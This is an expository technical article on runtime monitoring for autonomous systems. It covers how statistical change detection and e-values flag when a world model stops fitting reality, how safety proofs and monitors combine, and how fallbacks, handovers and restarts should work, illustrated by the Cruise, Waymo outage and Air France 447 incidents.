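Operators can also average over groups to limit the chance of making even one false report. The method in *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* (Hartog and Lei, 2026) reports a variable only if every group containing it has an average e-value of at least 1/α, which is 20 here. Slips and wheel speed pass, but camera error fails because its average with the battery and the gripper is 15.4. If the e-values come from e-processes, the probability of ever making a false report is at most 5%.

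### Variables that arrive over time

The list of variables may grow as engineers add sensors and software. Online testing procedures decide on each new hypothesis as it arrives, without knowing how many more will come. LORD starts with an error budget, uses part of it on each test and regains some with every discovery. SAFFRON works similarly but deducts from the budget only when a p-value is large, which saves budget when many of the hypotheses are false. Both procedures' guarantees require the p-values to be independent, or at least valid given the earlier results.

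The e-value procedure e-LOND allows any dependence. It rejects hypothesis number t if the e-value is at least

1 / (α γ_t (D + 1)),

where D is the number of earlier discoveries and the shares γ₁, γ₂, … add up to 1. With α = 5% and γ_t = 1/(t(t + 1)), the first hypothesis needs an e-value of 40. The tenth needs 2,200 if there have been no discoveries, but only 440 if there have been four.

These procedures test each hypothesis once, but a monitor retests the same hypotheses at every step. *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (Lee, Chen and Li, 2025) addresses this problem when monitored sensors can join and leave. The Shiryaev-Roberts statistic has expected value t after t steps without a change, so dividing it by t gives an e-value. The paper's procedure, SHEREF, applies e-BH to these e-values at every step. It keeps the FDR within its limit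 at each fixed time, even if the sensors depend on each other and the choice of sensors depends on past data.

### Error over patience

A guarantee at each fixed time doesn't cover an operator who acts on the first alarm. Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that any monitor with a finite average run length (ARL) has a worst-case false discovery rate (FDR) of 1. Such a monitor eventually reports a change even when nothing has changed, and if the operator stops at that moment, everything reported is false. Raising the ARL delays the false report but doesn't lower the worst-case FDR. The worst-case probability of at least one false report is also 1.

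In simulations of 100 streams of normal data, monitored for up to 400 steps with no change, an older CUSUM-based procedure made at least one false report in 91% of runs, even though it keeps the false discovery rate (FDR) at 5% at each fixed time.

They therefore propose measuring error relative to the time spent monitoring, which they call error over patience (EOP):

EOP = the largest possible value of (error rate at time τ) / E[τ],

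where τ is any stopping rule with a finite expected duration and the streams may change at any times or never. An EOP of at most α limits the error rate to αB for any operator whose expected monitoring time is at most B. For example, α = 0.05/10,000 gives an FDR of at most 5% over a shift of 10,000 moves, however the operator decides when to stop within it. It also implies an ARL of at least 1/α, which here is 200,000 moves.

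e-d-BH achieves this by running an e-detector on each stream and applying the e-BH thresholds to the values. The proof is the same as for e-BH, except that an unchanged stream's statistic has an expected value of at most E[τ] instead of 1. With 1,000 variables and this α, the threshold for a single report is 200 million, which takes about 204 moves in the wind to reach. If 100 variables change together, the threshold falls to two million, which takes about 154 moves. A simpler variant, e-d-Bonferroni, applies the highest threshold to every stream and limits the expected *number* of false reports.

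The ARL guarantee weakens once some variables have really changed, because their high values lower the threshold for the others. If at most nine variables ever change, the expected wait for the first false report is at least 1/(10α), or 20,000 moves. With e-d-Bonferroni, this lower bound stays at 200,000 moves.

Both procedures require each e-detector to remain valid given the data from every stream. A camera that shows whether the robot will slip on its next move would break this condition for an e-detector that bets on slips, because an operator watching the images could stop just before a clean move. The streams may otherwise depend on each other.

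In another simulation, the means of 10 or 50 of the 100 streams rose by half a standard deviation after 100 steps. The table gives the average number of steps until the monitor had reported at least 80% of the changed streams.

| Monitor | Any false alarm within 400 steps if nothing changes | Delay, 10 changed | Delay, 50 changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate Shiryaev-Roberts monitors | 97% | 61 | 68 |
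| e-d-Bonferroni | 3% | 104 | 112 |
| e-d-BH | 3% | 85 | 77 |
| SHEREF | 6% | 77 | 68 |

SHEREF was faster than e-d-BH because its thresholds start low and rise with time. Its guarantee doesn't cover stopping at the first report, although it rarely raised a false alarm in this experiment.

Procedures that raise a single alarm for the whole system were usually faster still, because they can pool evidence across streams. Procedures that name the changed streams can't do this, because their guarantee has to hold for every combination of changes. Even if 999 robots are in the wind, for example, their slips can't be used to prove that the last one is too. Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that for independent normal streams, both of their procedures have the shortest possible delay to first order as α shrinks.

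Operators who want an ordinary 5% FDR at any stopping time can replace the e-detectors with e-processes, but late changes then take longer to detect. With 1,000 variables and a share of 1/(s(s + 1)) for each possible start time s, a wind that reaches one robot at move 10,000 takes about 300 moves to detect.

### Later work on error over patience

Lee and colleagues point out that Dandapanthula and Ramdas's framework needs a fixed set of streams. Their own procedure allows sensors to be added or removed, but it limits the error only at fixed times. Dandapanthula and Ramdas also leave open how to handle streams that change more than once and how to permanently remove a stream after the monitor has reported it. Their guarantee covers the set of variables reported at the moment of stopping, so the error rate across all past reports combined could be higher.

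Methods that keep the FDR low forever become slow to detect late changes, as any monitor with a lifetime guarantee does. Halme and Koivunen present EOP as a response to this problem, and it avoids the slowdown by letting its bound weaken as monitoring goes on. With α = 0.05/10,000, the bound guarantees nothing to an operator who expects to watch for 200,000 moves or more. For a single variable, the EOP limit is the condition that Ramdas proved characterises alarms from e-detectors.

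*Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) limits the chance of at least one false alarm within a moving window. It sets the thresholds by simulation, so operators need a realistic simulator of normal conditions. A world model can serve as that simulator, but the thresholds are then only as reliable as the model's description of how the variables depend on each other.

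## How do a safety proof and a monitor combine into one guarantee?

The scheme of Dalrymple and colleagues, which pairs a safety proof with monitoring of the world model, also underlies a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. In the programme's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI that works out the real-world consequences of another AI's actions and keeps it within agreed limits. The thesis calls for run-time checks that incoming data fit the mathematical model, "especially the propositions claimed about it in a safety proof", and for a backup policy that takes over when the verifier can't show that the main policy is safe.

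The programme has since changed its aims. In November 2025 it stopped looking for a team to develop specialised AI for this workflow because, as Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. In the revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann moved £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs and called an international consensus on gatekeepers less likely. According to the programme's web page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA cancelled a planned call for applications to physical systems and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. Run-time monitoring remains in the plan as an extra layer of defence. Ammann still describes systems whose main controller, monitor and backup controller have a joint certificate, but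 the programme will probably produce less evidence about them than it first intended.

Once the real system stops fitting the model, a safety proof about the model no longer covers it, and "all bets are off", as Mitsch and Platzer (2016) put it in *ModelPlex*. The usual remedy is a monitor that can detect the mismatch and switch the system to something safer. How well this works depends on how much harm can happen before the switch.

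### Adding up the harm

Suppose a proof shows that harm has probability at most ε while the model holds. The life of the system then has up to three periods: before the mismatch, from the mismatch until the system has finished switching to its fallback, and after that. Any harm must happen in one of them, so

P(harm) ≤ ε + P(harm between mismatch and completed fallback) + P(harm under the fallback).

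The first term needs justifying because the proof assumes a process that obeys the model forever, and the real one doesn't. Imagine a second robot that has the same slips as the real one until the mismatch, after which a computer draws its slips from the model. This robot obeys the model at every step, so by the proof its probability of ever coming to harm is at most ε. The two robots have the same history until the mismatch, so any harm to the real robot before then also happens to the imaginary one. The real robot's probability of harm before the mismatch is therefore at most ε.

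This elementary argument works for any monitor, however bad. The mismatch is the first step at which the model doesn't admit the true distribution of the next observation. If a false alarm comes before the mismatch, the second period starts at the alarm, and the imaginary robot ignores the alarm and carries on.

Suppose the proof's bound is 1 in 10,000 and a mismatch causes harm with probability 1 in 100,000 per step. For the robot at an average run length (ARL) of 10,000, Lorden's formula gives a detection delay of 98 steps, and the system needs 5 more to react. The middle term is 103 × 0.00001, or about 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the proof's bound. Making the proof's bound ten times tighter would reduce the sum of the first two terms only from 0.113% to 0.104%, while halving the 98-step detection delay would reduce it to 0.064%. If only one mission in ten ever meets a mismatch, the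 middle term shrinks to about the size of the proof's bound.

The result depends heavily on how dangerous the mismatch is:

| Chance of harm per step during the mismatch | Harm within 103 steps | Harm within the 5 reaction steps alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.0005% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.10% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.8% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 64% | 4.9% |

In the last row, even a monitor that detected the mismatch instantly would leave a risk almost 500 times the proof's bound. The same is true of sudden hazards, such as the wind rising just as the robot reaches the ledge, where the middle term is about 9% with any sensible monitor. For such hazards, either the proof must cover the changed world, or the system must check before each action that it could survive a deviation.

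### Deriving the monitor from the proof

ModelPlex, a method by Mitsch and Platzer, applies to machines whose models combine a controller's decisions with physical equations. Their running example is a water tank that must not overflow. Suppose the tank holds 100 litres, the flow can be anything from 1 litre per second out to 1 litre per second in, and the controller makes a decision at least every 10 seconds. If the tank contains x litres, any inflow up to (100 − x)/10 litres per second is safe until the next decision. A theorem prover can show that the tank never overflows if the controller obeys this limit.

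The simplest monitor would check whether the tank has overflowed, but by then it is too late. ModelPlex instead starts from the statement "some run of the model leads from the previous state to the present one". The theorem prover simplifies this statement step by step, and whatever it can't settle in advance becomes a formula to check while the system runs. For the tank, the formula requires that

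- the chosen flow lies between −1 and (100 − old level)/10,
- the new level equals the old level plus flow × time,
- neither level is negative, and at most 10 seconds have passed.

If the level is 95 litres and the controller chooses an inflow of 0.2, the level should be 97 after 10 seconds. A reading of 99 does not satisfy the formula, even though the tank is still safe. Mitsch and Platzer prove that if every pair of successive readings satisfies the formula, the safety proof applies to the real run so far.

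This method gives three monitors. The model monitor compares the last two readings, as above. The controller monitor checks each decision before it reaches the valves and substitutes a safe one if necessary, so the controller can be unverified. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) describes the same technique for a car controlled by a neural network. The prediction monitor works out the worst state the system could reach before the next decision. If the real flow may differ from the chosen one by up to 0.3, choosing an inflow of 0.4 at 95 litres could bring the level to 102, so the monitor rejects that choice.

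With a prediction monitor, the middle term of the bound is zero as long as the real deviation stays within the assumed limit and the fallback works. Mitsch and Platzer stress that without such a limit no guarantee is possible. Exact equations would set off the model monitor at almost every real reading, so the model must allow for sensor errors, which requires a more cautious controller. With a sensor error of up to 1 litre, the highest safe inflow at a reading of 95 falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

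*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares ModelPlex with Simplex, an older design in which a trusted controller can take over from an untrusted one. Simplex monitors only the controls, while ModelPlex also monitors the physics. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors reveal only part of the state.

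These monitors have no false-alarm rate, because a single transition either fits the model or doesn't. For the same reason, they can't detect a change in probabilities. The robot's model allows both a slip and a clean move, so every move fits it, whether the slip rate is 0.25 or 0.45.

### Confidence in each assumption

Some assumptions of a proof can't be checked from two readings, for instance that the system started in a safe region or that sensor noise is small. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, estimate the probability that each one holds. Their method has three steps:

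1. Verify the system under explicit assumptions, and write down which combination of them is enough for safety.
2. Build a monitor for each assumption that outputs a confidence between 0 and 1, and calibrate it on test data, so that an assumption with a confidence of 0.8 holds about 80% of the time.
3. Combine the confidences in a way that matches the logical formula from step 1.

If safety depends on two assumptions both being true, the simplest way to combine the confidence in each is to multiply them. A robot that is 90% confident in its slip rate and 80% confident in its position would have a combined confidence of 72%.

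Overconfidence is the dangerous error, so Ruchkin and colleagues measure the largest amount by which the stated confidence exceeds the true probability. Because the assumptions together guarantee safety, safety is at least as probable as all the assumptions holding. Any limit on overconfidence about the assumptions therefore also limits overconfidence about safety.

Underconfidence is harder to limit, since a system can be safe even when its assumptions fail. The average error about safety, in either direction, is at most e₁ + e₂ + e₃. Here e₁ is the chance that a real run is safe when the model can't produce it, e₂ is the chance that a run of the model is safe when it breaks the assumptions, and e₃ is the average error of the combined confidence about the assumptions.

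For a product of two monitors, e₃ is at most

√(Var M₁ × Var M₂) + a₁ + a₂ + a₁a₂,

where M₁ and M₂ are the two confidences and a₁ and a₂ are their largest calibration errors (unless 4a₁a₂ is larger). If both errors are 0.05 and both confidences have a standard deviation of 0.2, this gives 0.14. The limit on overconfidence is weaker. Even with two perfectly calibrated monitors it is 0.25, because a product of 0.5 guarantees only that each assumption has a probability of at least 0.5, and both together at least 0.25.

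These bounds treat the two assumptions as independent once the combined confidence is known. Ruchkin and colleagues say this errs on the safe side unless the assumptions share a cause of failure, as they did in the example of two brakes on one battery.

Tests of the method used a car climbing a hill and an underwater vehicle following a pipeline, both with neural-network controllers. The table gives the average error of each confidence as a prediction of safety.

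| Confidence | Car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| First assumption alone | 0.285 | 0.111 |
| Second assumption alone | 0.241 | 0.239 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.107 |

The product clearly helped with the car but hardly improved on the better single monitor for the vehicle. An average error of 0.1 is also a thousand times the proof's bound of 1 in 10,000. A confidence with that much error can help decide when a system should become more careful, but it is far too coarse to be a term in the combined bound.

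### Testing the certificate itself

A third approach focuses on the supermartingale certificate, which is central to many proofs about random systems. The certificate is a function of the state that falls, in expectation, by at least a set amount at every step. If it also falls this way in the real system, the proof's conclusion holds there even if the model is wrong in other ways.

*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* illustrates this with a robot that starts at distance 10 from its target. Each step takes it 0.01 closer, or 0.01 further away if it slips. With a slip rate of 0.25, the distance falls by 0.005 per step on average, which proves that the robot will reach its target. The model leaves out a hill between distances 7 and 3, where the slip rate rises to

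0.25 + a × (1 − |x − 5|/2)

at distance x, with a measuring how steep the hill is. With a = 0.2, the rate peaks at 0.45 halfway across, the same as in the windy example.

The monitor scores each step by how much the certificate changes beyond what the proof allows, suitably scaled. Here a slip scores 0.75 and a clean move −0.25, so the average is zero at a slip rate of 0.25. Staking everything on these scores multiplies the wealth by 1.75 after a slip and by 0.75 after a clean move, almost the same as in the likelihood-ratio bet. The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20, and the probability that this happens before the first violation of the certificate is at most 5%. The proof freezes the wealth at the first violation, as with the imaginary robot above.

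The hill occupies only part of the route, so the paper compares several ways of choosing the stake. One weighs all past scores equally, another favours recent scores, and a third favours scores from nearby states. On the hill, the median delay before an alarm was between 441 and 670 steps, depending on the weighting. The robot would need 800 steps to cross the hill even at the normal slip rate, so the median alarm came while it was still there.

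The other tests used a threshold of 20 as well, with 50 runs of each setting:

| Disturbance | Equal weights: runs detected | Nearby states: runs detected | Median delay, nearby states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building loses 8% more heat | 0 | 50 | 3,043 |
| Building loses 12% more heat | 0 | 50 | 732 |
| Feedback controller 5% too weak | 19 | 16 | most runs undetected |
| Feedback controller 20% too weak | 50 | 50 | 2,264 |

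In the building, the certificate failed in some states but held on average over the whole run, so a bettor who averaged over everything had no expected gain. The third row is more worrying because the weakened controller violated the certificate at every step, yet the monitors missed the violation in most runs because it was small compared with the noise.

### The whole model or only what the proof uses?

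A monitor of the certificate ignores model errors that don't matter to the proof. If the hill robot slipped on only 5% of its steps, its model would be wrong, but the distance would fall faster than the proof requires. A monitor of the whole model, like the one by Kurečka and colleagues, would still raise an alarm.

Reducing each observation to one score also discards evidence. If the hill robot's model predicted the readings of a tilt sensor, a whole-model monitor could detect the hill within a few steps, long before there were enough slips to reveal it. The narrow monitor can't warn of problems the proof doesn't cover, such as an overheating battery. Operators can run both monitors and divide the false-alarm allowance between them.

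Whether a deviation from the assumptions matters depends on the system as well as the environment. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes two versions of a program that adds up the distance between GPS points. Both are correct if each line of input holds a time, a latitude and a longitude. If a new sensor adds altitude to each line, the first version ignores it and works normally, but the second reads the altitude as the next time, and its monitor soon raises an alarm. If the line breaks disappear, the second version works normally, but the first reads only one point and gives a wrong distance without an alarm. An ideal monitor would raise an alarm only for deviations that make the result wrong, but Sokolsky and colleagues consider it hard to say in general which those are.

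### Silence and missed detections

A limit on false alarms applies only when the model holds, so it does not limit missed detections, which happen when the world differs from the model, even slightly. A monitor that never raises an alarm has no false alarms, but the middle term of the combined bound then covers the whole rest of the mission.

A guarantee of detection needs a minimum size for the violation. The certificate paper proves that if the expected score is at least μ at every step, a suitable bettor raises an alarm with probability 1 − γ within

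(8/μ²) × log(1/(δργ))

steps, where δ is the false-alarm limit and ρ the money the bettor has when the violation starts. With δ and γ at 5% and one unit of money, this gives about 1,200 steps for a slip rate of 0.45, where μ is 0.2. For the controller that was 5% too weak, μ was about 0.0096, and the formula gives more than half a million steps.

One remedy is a proof that covers more mismatch than the monitor allows. If the monitor tests for a slip rate of 0.25 and the proof covers every rate up to some higher limit, any rate that breaks the proof is well above 0.25, and the monitor can detect it within a known time. The table assumes a CUSUM designed for the proof's limit, with an ARL of at least 10,000, and uses Lorden's formula for the delay.

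| Highest slip rate the proof covers | Certified chance of a fall at the ledge | Longest average delay for any higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.6% | no limit |
| 0.26 | 1.8% | 34,800 moves |
| 0.30 | 2.7% | 1,440 moves |
| 0.35 | 4.3% | 372 moves |
| 0.45 | 9.1% | 98 moves |

A wider margin makes the middle term smaller and the first term larger. The monitor will also raise alarms about rates such as 0.30 that a proof up to 0.35 would have covered, so the system stops more often than necessary.

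The operators can also measure the mismatch instead of waiting for an alarm. If the proof gives the risk as a function of the slip rate, they can use an upper confidence limit on that rate that is valid at every moment. For example, if the limit is 0.30, the chance of a fall is at most 2.7% per visit. This works only while the rate is steady, because a limit on the average so far would lag behind a recent rise.

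In the certificate experiments, testing a stricter condition raised more alarms. In 48 settings with neural-network controllers, the bettor that favoured nearby states raised an alarm in 43.1% of runs when it tested only that the certificate didn't rise on average, and in 77.8% of the same runs when it tested for an average fall of at least 0.0005 per step. Some of the extra alarms will have been early warnings, and others will have interrupted systems that still met the weaker condition.

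## What should the system do after an alarm?

An alarm prevents harm only if the system then does something safer. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that a system in use must notice when its assumptions stop holding and also work out what that means for safe operation. The alarm helps little with the second task, because a large prediction error can come from a change in the world, a faulty sensor or an attack, and as Yu notes, the error isn't enough to tell which.

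Operators therefore have to plan the response in advance, and each option has assumptions of its own:

| Response | What it assumes | How it could fail for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter limits, such as a lower speed or more distance from the ledge | the model is only slightly wrong | the wind is stronger than the extra margin allows |
| A simpler backup controller | the backup's own assumptions hold, and it can still reach safety | the robot is already too close to the ledge |
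| A stop | the robot can stand still, and standing still is safe | it blocks a fire exit |
| Handover to a person | the person has the information, skill and time to take over | the robot falls before the person has understood the problem |
| Relearning the model and proving safety again | there is time, and a safe way to collect data | it parks and collects no data on slips |

### A backup that doesn't need the old model

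The fallback takes over when there is evidence that the world model no longer fits. If the fallback's safety proof assumes the same model, both that proof and the main controller's become unreliable. The fallback's safety therefore has to rest on weaker assumptions that the alarm has not refuted.

The robot's alarm is evidence against a slip rate of 25%, but not against the assumption that locked wheels hold the robot in place, so a fallback that only locks the wheels is still justified. Driving away from the ledge is harder to justify, because the robot makes headway only if it slips on fewer than half of its moves. After 98 windy moves with 45% slips, the estimated rate is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so the true rate could still be above one half.

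The Simplex architecture from the previous section is the usual way to provide the backup policy that Dalrymple called for. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a version in which a simple, verifiable backup takes over from the unverified controller when the system approaches an unsafe region. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the aim is to let the learned controller act only while the assumptions behind its safety hold, rather than to verify the controller itself. The two controllers also need separate evidence, because one bad image can mislead both if they depend on the same camera.

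### Staying where the backup still works

A backup is useful only in states from which it can still reach safety, which engineers call its recoverable region. Suppose the robot works beside a long edge on its right, and its backup simply drives left. Each clean move takes it one cell further from the edge and each slip takes it one cell closer. If it starts k cells away and its slip rate q is below one half, the chance that it ever goes over is (q / (1 − q))^k:

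| Distance from the edge | Slip rate 0.25 | Slip rate 0.35 | Slip rate 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cells | 3.7% | 16% | 55% |
| 5 cells | 0.4% | 4.5% | 37% |
| 10 cells | 0.002% | 0.2% | 13% |
| 23 cells | negligible | negligible | 1% |

Designers who accept a 1% chance that the backup fails would let the robot work five cells from the edge if they calculated with the original model. In the wind, the backup would then fail more than a third of the time. If they calculated with a slip rate of 0.45 instead, they would have to keep the robot 23 cells away.

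The robot can switch to its backup whenever it comes within 23 cells, whether or not the monitor has raised an alarm. Each approach in undetected wind then carries only a 1% risk, but ten a day add up to almost 10%, so the monitor is still needed to end these approaches.

If the switch depends on the alarm alone, the robot needs extra room for the detection delay. Suppose it follows a fixed schedule with equal numbers of left and right moves. In calm air it stays in place on average, but in the wind it drifts towards the edge by 0.4 cells per move. A CUSUM that tests moves in both directions, with an average run length (ARL) of 10,000, takes about 77 moves to detect the wind by Lorden's formula. The robot drifts about 31 cells in that time, so it would have to work 54 cells from the edge instead of 23.

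These distances apply only to this backup controller. Ma and colleagues recommend judging recovery relative to a specified backup, and a backup that locks the wheels might work two cells from the edge. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes how engineers decide when to switch. Some rules predict only one control period ahead. Other methods check a proposed sequence of commands while the system runs, and use a stored safe plan if the check takes too long.

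### Stopping or pulling over

Stopping seems to need the fewest assumptions. In its report on the power cut described below, *Fortune* (2025) describes autonomous cars as generally programmed to stop when they are uncertain. Many can also pull over to avoid blocking traffic.

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw them into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked hard but still hit them. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the driverless car stopped, but its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The car then tried to pull over and dragged the pedestrian forward.

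The pull-over was itself a fallback that Cruise had designed to reduce risk after a collision. It depended on a correct diagnosis when there was reason to doubt the software's model of the scene. If the impact had been from the side, staying put would have blocked a lane, whereas pulling over with a person under the car could kill them. When the diagnosis is uncertain, the safer response is the one whose worst outcome is least bad. Cruise's software update would have kept the car stationary.

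Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Such collisions are too rare for a monitor to count, so Cruise estimated their frequency by searching its driving records and running simulations.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that a sudden stop can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing, supporting a person or holding a hazardous object. Such a robot may have to put down its load or retreat under control before it stops.

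### When a whole fleet falls back at once

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and darkened its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for confirmation before proceeding, and these came faster than the company could answer them. Waymo had introduced this check as a precaution during early deployment, and it had worked in smaller outages.

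ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure probably also counts stoppages, since Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) put the local fleet at about 1,000. SFCTA also reported that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. One emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

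Such a system can quickly become overloaded. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour, each answer takes one minute, and 20 people are on duty. The staff have time to spare. If an outage makes each car ask after every six minutes of driving, the staff can still give only 20 answers a minute. Each car then gets one answer every 50 minutes and spends about 44 of those minutes waiting.

A plan that works for one car can fail for a fleet if the same event triggers every car's fallback. As an immediate remedy, Waymo gave its cars information about outages so they could cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights were out. It also paused the service and told the cars to pull over, then returned them to its depots in waves.

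### Handing over to people

Air France flight 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals probably blocked its airspeed probes. The measured speeds disagreed and the autopilot disconnected, which left two copilots flying by hand while the captain rested. The French accident investigators' *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (BEA, 2012) found that the plane left its flight envelope, the range of conditions in which it can fly safely, less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. It stalled, and hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection.

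The original fault, wrong speeds on the cockpit displays, lasted about a minute at most, but by then the pilots had put the plane into a steep climb. Neither copilot had practised, at high altitude, flying by hand or following the procedure for unreliable airspeed.

Handing control to a person helps if the person knows something that the automatic system doesn't. On flight 447, the pilots had the same faulty speeds as the autopilot and less time to interpret them. The computers detected that the speeds disagreed but showed the pilots no failure message about it. A different alarm sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. The stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. BEA also found that the stall warning stops when the measured speed drops below 60 knots, because the computers treat the sensor data it depends on as invalid, so a plane can be in a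 deep stall with no stall warning.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that a system handing over control report the current state, the hazard, its own limits, the available actions and the time left. It also recommends recording the time of the handover and whether the recipient accepted control. Fast hazards still need an automatic response, so the robot would do better to lock its wheels first and then call a person.

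### Responding in steps

The robot doesn't have to wait for conclusive evidence before it becomes more careful. Its operators could give the CUSUM several thresholds, with delays by Lorden's formula:

| Guaranteed average run length | Moves after the wind starts | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49 | slow down and keep further from the edge |
| 10,000 | 98 | switch to the backup and park |
| 1,000,000 | 147 | take the robot out of service and relearn the model |

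If the first step cuts the risk per move to a tenth, the harm expected before the robot parks falls by almost half, because the last 49 moves together carry only about as much risk as five moves at the original level. The drawback is that the robot will occasionally slow down needlessly. The last row needs data from moves made after parking, for example in a test area.

The right step also depends on how much margin remains. Ma and colleagues describe a car turning left across traffic with a hidden pedestrian crossing. The car can turn, adjust its timing, creep forward to see more, wait, or abandon the turn. Creeping forward corresponds to the probing moves described earlier, which the robot should skip if it is already close to the edge.

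With ordinary significance tests, operators have to fix the error level before they see the data. In 2024 the statistician Peter Grünwald proved that e-values remove this restriction. Suppose operators are willing to spend an average of £1,000 on responses when the model is right. They may then take any action that costs at most £1,000 times the e-value. With an e-value of 3 they can order a £3,000 inspection, and with an e-value of 20 they can take the robot out of service at a cost of £20,000. If the model is right, the e-value averages at most 1, so the expected cost is at most £1,000, even if the operators think of the possible actions only after seeing the e-value.

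The reciprocal of a p-value can't replace the e-value in this rule. If the model is right, the p-value is uniform between 0 and 1, so the average of its reciprocal is infinite.

The guarantee covers one decision at one moment, so operators can't reapply the rule at each new peak of the evidence. But with fixed steps at 3 and 20, Ville's inequality limits the expected cost of each step to £1,000, or £2,000 in total.

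### Harm from false alarms

A false alarm can be dangerous if the fallback is. Let f be the chance that a needless fallback causes harm, h the chance of harm on each move in unnoticed wind, and ρ the chance that wind starts on any given move. With an ARL of γ, the harm per move from false alarms and late detection together is about

f/γ + ρ × h × log γ / KL,

which is smallest when γ = f × KL / (ρ × h). If f is 1 in 1,000 and both h and ρ are 1 in 100,000, the safest ARL for the robot is 940,000 moves. With an ARL of 10,000, the total harm would be about seven times as high, although the monitor would detect the wind sooner.

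The formula assumes that people respond to every alarm. With an ARL of 10,000 and wind once in 100,000 moves, the operators would see about ten false alarms for every real one and would probably start to ignore the alarms. With an ARL of 940,000, they would see about one false alarm for every nine real ones. On flight 447, the stall warning sounded briefly soon after the autopilot disconnected, and BEA suggests that this may have made the crew doubt the warning later. Crews in earlier incidents had frequently doubted the stall warning.

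### Choosing the data for a new model

Once the robot is safe, its operators need to know when the change began, so that they can separate data from before the change from data after it. The CUSUM already provides an estimate, because the best-fitting start is the move after the statistic was last at zero. In the earlier eleven-move example, this estimate was correct, but another start fitted the data almost equally well.

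If the estimated start of the change is too early, the new data will include calm moves. If 50 calm moves join 98 windy ones, the expected slip rate is 38% instead of 45%, so the new model underestimates slipping. Leaving out the moves around the estimated start is safer.

The moves that set off the alarm are also a biased sample, because an alarm is more likely during an unlucky stretch. In the example, the robot slipped on five of the seven windy moves before the alarm, or 71%. Data collected after the alarm avoid this bias. To estimate a slip rate near 45% with a standard error of 2 percentage points, the robot needs about 620 new moves, preferably away from any ledge.

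Yu recommends storing new data separately until someone has checked where they came from. The records should also mark when the fallback was in control. Otherwise, a later model could learn the fallback's cautious behaviour as normal operation, which would weaken the boundary that had protected the system.

The old proof may fail under an accurate new model, as it would for the robot in the wind. The operators would then have to change the robot's route so that it would fall only after six slips in a row, which has a probability of 0.8% at a slip rate of 0.45.

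### Restarting the monitor and clearing the alarm

The new monitor should test the new certified model and count only observations made after the operators finalized it, because data that influenced the model can't be used to test its forecasts. If the monitor restarts automatically with each retrained model, slow drift can escape detection, as an earlier section showed.

If each restart uses a new 5% limit on the chance of a false alarm, those chances add up, as they did with the daily test. The operators can instead start with a 2.5% limit and halve it at each restart, which keeps the total below 5%. Each halving delays detection in the wind by only about seven moves.

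Sometimes the operators find no cause and clear the alarm. If the monitor has a lifetime guarantee, they can keep its evidence by continuing to multiply e-values. For example, if the alarm came at 20 and a second run reaches 5, the combined e-value is 100.

A controller suspended by an alarm should not be able to clear that alarm. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends naming who has the authority to resolve an alarm for each monitored condition, and resuming only after that authority is renewed. It also recommends limiting the number of automatic recovery attempts. Cruise paused its driverless cars after a review of about three weeks. It installed the update first in test cars with human supervisors and committed to updating the driverless cars before they returned to service.

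### Proving safety again

Changing the model can invalidate more than the main proof. In the robot's case, a new slip rate also changes the distance at which the backup works. Yu warns that new sensors or software can invalidate timing assumptions, and that a new dynamics model can invalidate a safety filter's margins. The survey recommends testing each update on a fixed set of scenarios, then running it with limited authority, and keeping the old version ready in case of problems.

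Doing all this automatically would let a system keep learning without losing its guarantee. But Yu found that direct evidence on automatically re-certifying continuously updated world models "remains sparse", and that papers on adapting such models don't show that the models are still safe after the update.

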